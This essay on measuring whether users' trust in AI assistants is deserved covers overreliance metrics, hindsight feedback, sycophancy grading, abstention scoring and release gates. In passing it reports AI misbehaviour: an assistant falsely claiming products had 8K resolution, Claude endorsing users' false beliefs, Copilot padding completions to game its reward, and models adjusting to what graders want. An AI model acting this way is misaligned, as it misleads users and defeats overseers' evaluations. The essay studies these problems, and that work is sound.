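A team that compares the designs by how many answers users accept will choose design 1, by 91 to 77. But if accepting a wrong answer counts as 5 points of harm and rejecting a right one counts as 1, design 1's mistakes total 15 × 5 + 4 = 79 points and design 2's total 5 × 5 + 8 = 33. Design 2 leads to 10 fewer wrong acceptances and 4 more wrong rejections, so it does less harm unless a wrong acceptance is less than 0.4 times as harmful as a wrong rejection.

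Someone who ignored the assistant would in effect reject all 80 right answers, for a total penalty of 80. With these penalties, design 1 is therefore barely better than having no assistant, although its users accept nine answers in ten.

The main difficulty is finding enough wrong answers. With only 20 of them, the 95% confidence interval for design 1's overreliance runs from about 53% to 89%. If the assistant is wrong 2% of the time, the team has to check about 1,000 live answers to find 20 errors. Planting known errors in a test with volunteers takes much less work, and most of the medical experiments did something similar. But volunteers who suspect they are being tested may check answers more than ordinary users do.

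### Errors users would have made anyway

People sometimes accept an AI's wrong answer because they had already made the same mistake. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of how people rely on AI advice. In 20 of them, participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, which lets researchers calculate how often people who started out wrong switched to correct advice and how often people who started out right resisted wrong advice.

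Suppose design 1's users had already made the same mistake in 10 of the 15 cases where they accepted a wrong answer. That leaves 10 wrong answers they initially disagreed with, of which they accepted 5, so overreliance is 50% instead of 75% if only initial disagreements count. The 75% is the share of errors that users failed to catch, and the 50% is closer to the share that the assistant caused. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts only initial disagreements, so a team should check the definition before comparing its own rate with a published one.

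Asking users for a first answer takes their time and may change what the team is trying to measure. According to Raees and Papangelis, designs that make people think harder before accepting advice tend to improve reliance, so people who must give an answer first may be more careful than usual. Published rates are a poor substitute for a team's own test, since 20 of the 22 studies used lay participants and about a third used simulated AI.

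### Better decisions without better error-spotting

Some researchers measure only whether people make better decisions with an AI than without one, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes. This is simpler, but decisions can improve just because people agree more often with an AI that is usually right.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. The AI's advice was right for 75% of the cars. Some participants saw only its overall verdict. Others also saw explanations, separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, or both. The table compares the simplest display with the fullest.

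| | Overall verdict only | Separate verdicts and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Correct decisions | 61.8% | 66.9% |

The fuller display improved decisions, but there was no sign that it helped people tell right advice from wrong. People rejected wrong advice less often with it, though this could be chance, since the four displays didn't differ significantly on that measure. If we take the figures at face value and count a wrong acceptance as 5 and a wrong rejection as 1, the fuller display is slightly worse, with a total of 97.5 per 100 decisions compared with 94.7. It is better only if a wrong acceptance is less than about 3.6 times as bad as a wrong rejection.

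Most of the harm came from cases where the photograph and specification verdicts agreed. Showing this agreement raised the share of right advice that people followed from 70.8% to 80.0%, but cut the share of wrong advice they rejected from 37.5% to 25.0%. Showing disagreement had almost no effect. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether the verdicts agreed or not, and both verdicts came from the same model, so agreement was no reason to believe either verdict.

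Participants would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted all of the AI's output. Mishra and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI working alone. A team should therefore compare the decisions users make with the AI to both the AI's own decisions and the decisions users make without it.

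### Code that users keep

Makers of programming tools can measure reliance fairly easily because users delete or rewrite code that doesn't work. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes how the company first optimized its coding assistant, Copilot, for the share of suggestions that programmers accepted. GitHub realized that this could favour many short, simple suggestions, so it also began to count how many accepted characters stayed in the code. A new model raised this number by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%.

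An editor can record this automatically, and the measure catches some errors that programmers find after accepting the code. But programmers keep code with bugs they haven't noticed, so GitHub also has models complete code in real projects and checks whether the result builds and passes its tests.

### Ratings after the outcome

A rating given at the end of a conversation depends on how the user expects the advice to turn out, and the assistant can influence that expectation. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose collecting feedback once the evaluator has seen the outcome. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and could expose people to harm, so their training method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, simulates them:

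1. A shopper asks the assistant about some products and decides whether to buy one.
2. A language model simulates the result, such as whether the television has the 8K resolution the shopper needed.
3. An evaluator who has seen the simulated results compares two such interactions and picks the better one.
4. The developers train the assistant on these preferences.

The simulation can contain mistakes without encouraging the assistant to mislead if the simulator doesn't see the conversation. Its mistakes then don't depend on what the assistant said, so the assistant gains nothing by making a product sound better than it is.

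Liang and colleagues used language models as shoppers and evaluators during training. When they trained an assistant on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose while the benefit to shoppers fell. In one case the assistant falsely claimed that two products had 8K resolution. They then tested both kinds of training with 200 people, using 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. Each participant had a requirement to meet, asked about products whose features they couldn't see, and decided whether to buy. Participants rated the assistant, and then buyers learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone then rated the assistant again, and buyers could return the product.

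The benefit score was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something unsuitable. A suitable product scored up to 1, with the full point for the cheapest.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the shopper | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

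The first ratings were almost equal, and a team that used them would have slightly preferred the assistant that left people worse off than if they had bought nothing. The second ratings differed by more than a point. Hindsight training also seems to have made the model more truthful outside shopping. It averaged 0.50 on a set of hallucination tests (higher is better), compared with 0.44 for the original model and 0.43 after training on immediate feedback.

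This was a favourable case for hindsight, because a television's resolution is a matter of fact and buyers found out within minutes whether theirs was 8K. But people who didn't buy learned nothing new, so the second rating would not have penalised an assistant for talking them out of a good product.

Outside a simulation, the team has to ask people again later. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) describes a trial in which the UK AI Security Institute did this with 2,302 people. Participants talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, most of them about their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, about 95% completed a follow-up survey. Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, but they had no lasting gain in well-being over a control group that had talked about hobbies. A company that measured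 success by how many people followed the advice would have missed the lack of lasting benefit.

These participants came from a paid research panel, so a company that emails its customers weeks later should expect far fewer replies. Late ratings also miss harm that people never recognize. Sharma and colleagues studied conversations with Claude and found users who had ended relationships or lost money after Claude endorsed their false beliefs. Most of these users still held those beliefs.

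### Expert checks of real conversations

When users can't judge an answer, a team can have qualified people grade a random sample of live conversations against written criteria, with personal details removed and the users' ratings hidden. If 9% of conversations have a fault, measuring that rate to within 2 percentage points takes about 790 conversations, or roughly 130 hours of grading at ten minutes each. A large company can afford this, but a sample of that size would probably include no conversations with severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, which made up about 1 in 1,300 conversations with Claude.

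Companies use language models as graders to cover more conversations. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) started with a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. A classifier then assessed sycophancy by judging whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly.

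It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when the user pushed back against Claude and 9% when the user didn't. (Users pushed back in about 16% of conversations, which would make the overall rate about 10%, so these figures are approximate.)

The problem is therefore much more common in two subjects than it is on average. But a Claude model did these checks, not experts, and Anthropic verified only a small subset of the results by hand, using conversations that users had agreed to share when they left feedback. A Claude model may also miss faults that it shares with the model it is grading.

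A team can correct an automatic grader's estimate of the fault rate by having experts review random samples of both the conversations it flags and those it passes. Suppose the grader flags 9% of conversations. Experts confirm 80% of the flags and find the same fault in 3% of the rest. The estimated fault rate is then 0.09 × 80% + 0.91 × 3%, or 9.9%. A team that reviewed only the flagged conversations would miss more than a quarter of the faults.

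Experts can also help build the grader. For the UK trial, Luettgau and colleagues recruited clinicians, career coaches and family counsellors to write criteria and grade examples of advice, then trained a small language model on the grades. It was 96% accurate at separating safe from harmful advice, compared with 93% for GPT-4o without that training. This comparison left out the middle grade on a five-point scale, so accuracy on borderline advice is probably lower. On the full scale, the small model chose the right grade 70% of the time.

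During the trial, the grader screened every message from GPT-4o. A later manual review concluded that about 0.09% of the messages were potentially harmful and that, without screening, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one.

The criteria experts are asked to grade also matter. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts compared advice from language models with the top-voted advice on Reddit and ranked the models higher. GPT-4o did better than GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy. An overall expert score could therefore favour the more flattering model, unless the team treats sycophancy as a separate requirement.

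### Scoring that rewards admitting uncertainty

Many standard tests of language models discourage them from saying "I don't know." Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that if a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, a guess can only help. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined scored answers as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting uncertainty.

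They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question's instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model that has a probability p of being right can then expect this score if it answers:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 50% the penalty is 1 point, at 75% it is 3, and at 90% it is 9. (The paper gives the penalty at 75% as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

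Suppose two models have the same knowledge and take a test of 100 questions. Each has fairly high confidence in 70 of its answers and gets 66 of those right. The cautious model declines to answer the other 30, while the guessing model answers them all and gets 6 right.

| | Cautious model | Guessing model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 66 | 72 |
| Wrong | 4 | 28 |
| "I don't know" | 30 | 0 |
| Score when only right answers count | 66 | 72 |
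| Score with a 75% threshold | 54 | −12 |

The guessing model comes out ahead under the usual scoring but far behind under the new scoring. A team can switch easily because it can keep its existing questions and answer keys. It can also repeat the test at several thresholds to check whether the model answers less often and makes fewer errors as the threshold rises.

The argument about incentives is sound, but Kalai and colleagues didn't train a model with the new scoring to see how much its errors would fall. They also acknowledge that right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories. A biography may contain forty correct statements and one false one, and the scheme would count it as wrong. A product that scores better on such a test could also get lower ratings, since raters tend to reject hedged answers in preference data.

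### Tests that can stop a release

None of these measures protects users if the company releases the model regardless of the results. A promise to block releases over behaviour problems, such as the one OpenAI made after the GPT-4o update, works only if the team decides who can make exceptions, and chooses the test and the pass mark before it sees the results.

The wording of the rule also matters. Suppose the current model is sycophantic on 18 of 200 test prompts and the new one on 26. The rate has risen from 9% to 13%, but the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 10. A rule that blocks a model only if it is significantly worse would allow this release. If a stricter rule required evidence that sycophancy had risen by no more than 3 points, for example, the team would have to run a larger test before it could release the model. The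 stricter rule gives the team a reason to test properly, because a small test makes release harder instead of easier.

Anthropic stress-tested Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview using real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. It gave the new model part of each conversation, presented the earlier replies as the new model's own, and graded what it wrote next. The test is deliberately hard because models tend to stay consistent with what they have already written. In relationship guidance, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6.

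Anthropic had trained the new models on invented relationship problems based on the ways users push back. Because much else changed between versions, it doesn't claim that this training caused the improvement. The company also says it has begun to track whether Claude is honest and preserves users' autonomy in its recent system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Publishing such scores lets outsiders compare models. But Anthropic's account doesn't include a sycophancy rate that would have stopped either release.

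Tests of a model's behaviour don't measure how people respond to it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) identifies accurate sources and visible warnings about inconsistencies as promising ways to improve reliance, but recommends testing them with users before release. The used-car experiment supports this, since its designers expected separate verdicts to help people catch errors.

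### When nobody knows the right answer

Measuring whether trust is deserved requires knowing what a good answer is, which can be expensive to find out. In the used-car experiment, three independent automotive experts had to establish whether each asking price was reasonable. A question like "Should I leave my partner?" may have no answer that experts could establish.

Cost is the easier problem, because a team can check a sample of conversations and concentrate on risky subjects. Sharma and colleagues found potentially disempowering exchanges in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those on health and wellness, with much lower rates for software development. A company could therefore check a larger share of conversations on the first two subjects, then weight the results to estimate the rate for the whole product.

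Personal advice is harder to assess, but a team can still judge how the assistant reached it. For example, the team can see that a chatbot called someone's husband a narcissist after hearing only one side of the story, without knowing whether the marriage should end. Anthropic's sycophancy criteria work this way. But an assistant could meet them all and still give someone poor advice about their marriage, so the objection stands for advice of this kind.

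### Overriding what users want

When participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment were given a choice of three chatbots, most wanted to continue with the agreeable one. A company that gives them a more challenging chatbot because it thinks that is better for them is arguably being paternalistic. People can also judge advice for themselves. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which participants seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when the AI justified it badly.

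A good reply is that the later measures also rely on users' own judgment. The shoppers who returned their purchases decided for themselves that the assistant had served them badly. Some people who sent messages written by Claude regretted it, with comments such as "I should have listened to my own intuition". A shopper who is told that a television lacks 8K resolution is also still free to buy it. And people have hardly chosen a false answer if they thought it was true.

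This reply works less well for questions of value. When Sharma and colleagues tested Anthropic's preference model, they counted a direct answer as disempowering if the user had asked Claude to make a value judgment for them. They rated it better for Claude to refuse or to point the user back to their own values. Someone who asks a plain question and gets that response could reasonably find it patronizing. Sharma and colleagues also warn that putting a user's independence first in an acute crisis could delay urgent help.

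The objection is therefore weak when a company corrects factual errors, but strong when it decides how much comfort or direction an adult should want. A company can reasonably let users choose an encouraging tone, as long as it checks that the tone doesn't change the facts.

### Reliable but unused

People don't benefit from a reliable product if they don't trust it enough to use it. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, people missed 3.9% of the chances for the AI to help them, and it misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. The dermatologists who adopted only a tenth of the correct advice they needed had the same problem far more severely.

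Reliance rates count right answers that users reject, but they leave out people who never open the product. The worked example can include them by treating a question that nobody asks the assistant as a rejected answer, with an average loss of 80 per 100 questions. If design 2's warnings put people off so much that they used it for only half of their questions, the total loss would be (33 + 80)/2 = 56.5, still well below the 79 for design 1 with full use.

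The result changes if mistakes do little harm. When accepting a wrong answer counts as a loss of only 1, the total loss is 19 with design 1, 13 with design 2, and still 80 without the assistant. Design 2 is then better only if people use it for more than 91% of their questions. The objection is therefore weak for medical advice but strong for uses such as film suggestions, where a team should worry more about discouraging people from using the assistant.

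Honesty also doesn't always put people off. In the shopping study, the more truthful assistant's first rating was only 0.05 points lower. Trust ratings are useful when a product has tested well but people reject its right answers, because low trust may be the reason. The team can then give users better evidence, such as the test results, and check that any rise in acceptance comes from right answers.

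### Gaming the new measures

Goodhart's law applies to these measures too. When GitHub trained Copilot by reinforcement learning, an early version learned to pad its completions with comments, so GitHub had to add a penalty for unnecessary ones. A team could eliminate overreliance by attaching warnings so alarming that users rejected every answer, a loss of 80 in the worked example. An assistant could pass a crude sycophancy test by disagreeing with everyone.

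Pairing measures that fail in opposite directions prevents the simplest ways of gaming them. A measure of overreliance needs a measure of underreliance, and a sycophancy test needs some cases where the user is right and the assistant should agree. Teams can also treat scores above a set limit as suspicious, as Meta did with its ceiling on win rates. But a model may learn to recognize when it is being graded, and Højmark and colleagues' experiments suggest that some models already adjust their behaviour to what they believe the grader wants.

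The objection stands, but it isn't a reason to return to trust ratings, which are easier to raise without improving the product. The most useful precaution is probably to keep an expert-graded sample of conversations out of training and out of the choice between candidate models. The team has to pay for a new sample regularly, because once it has used the old one to choose a model, that model's score on it will be partly luck.
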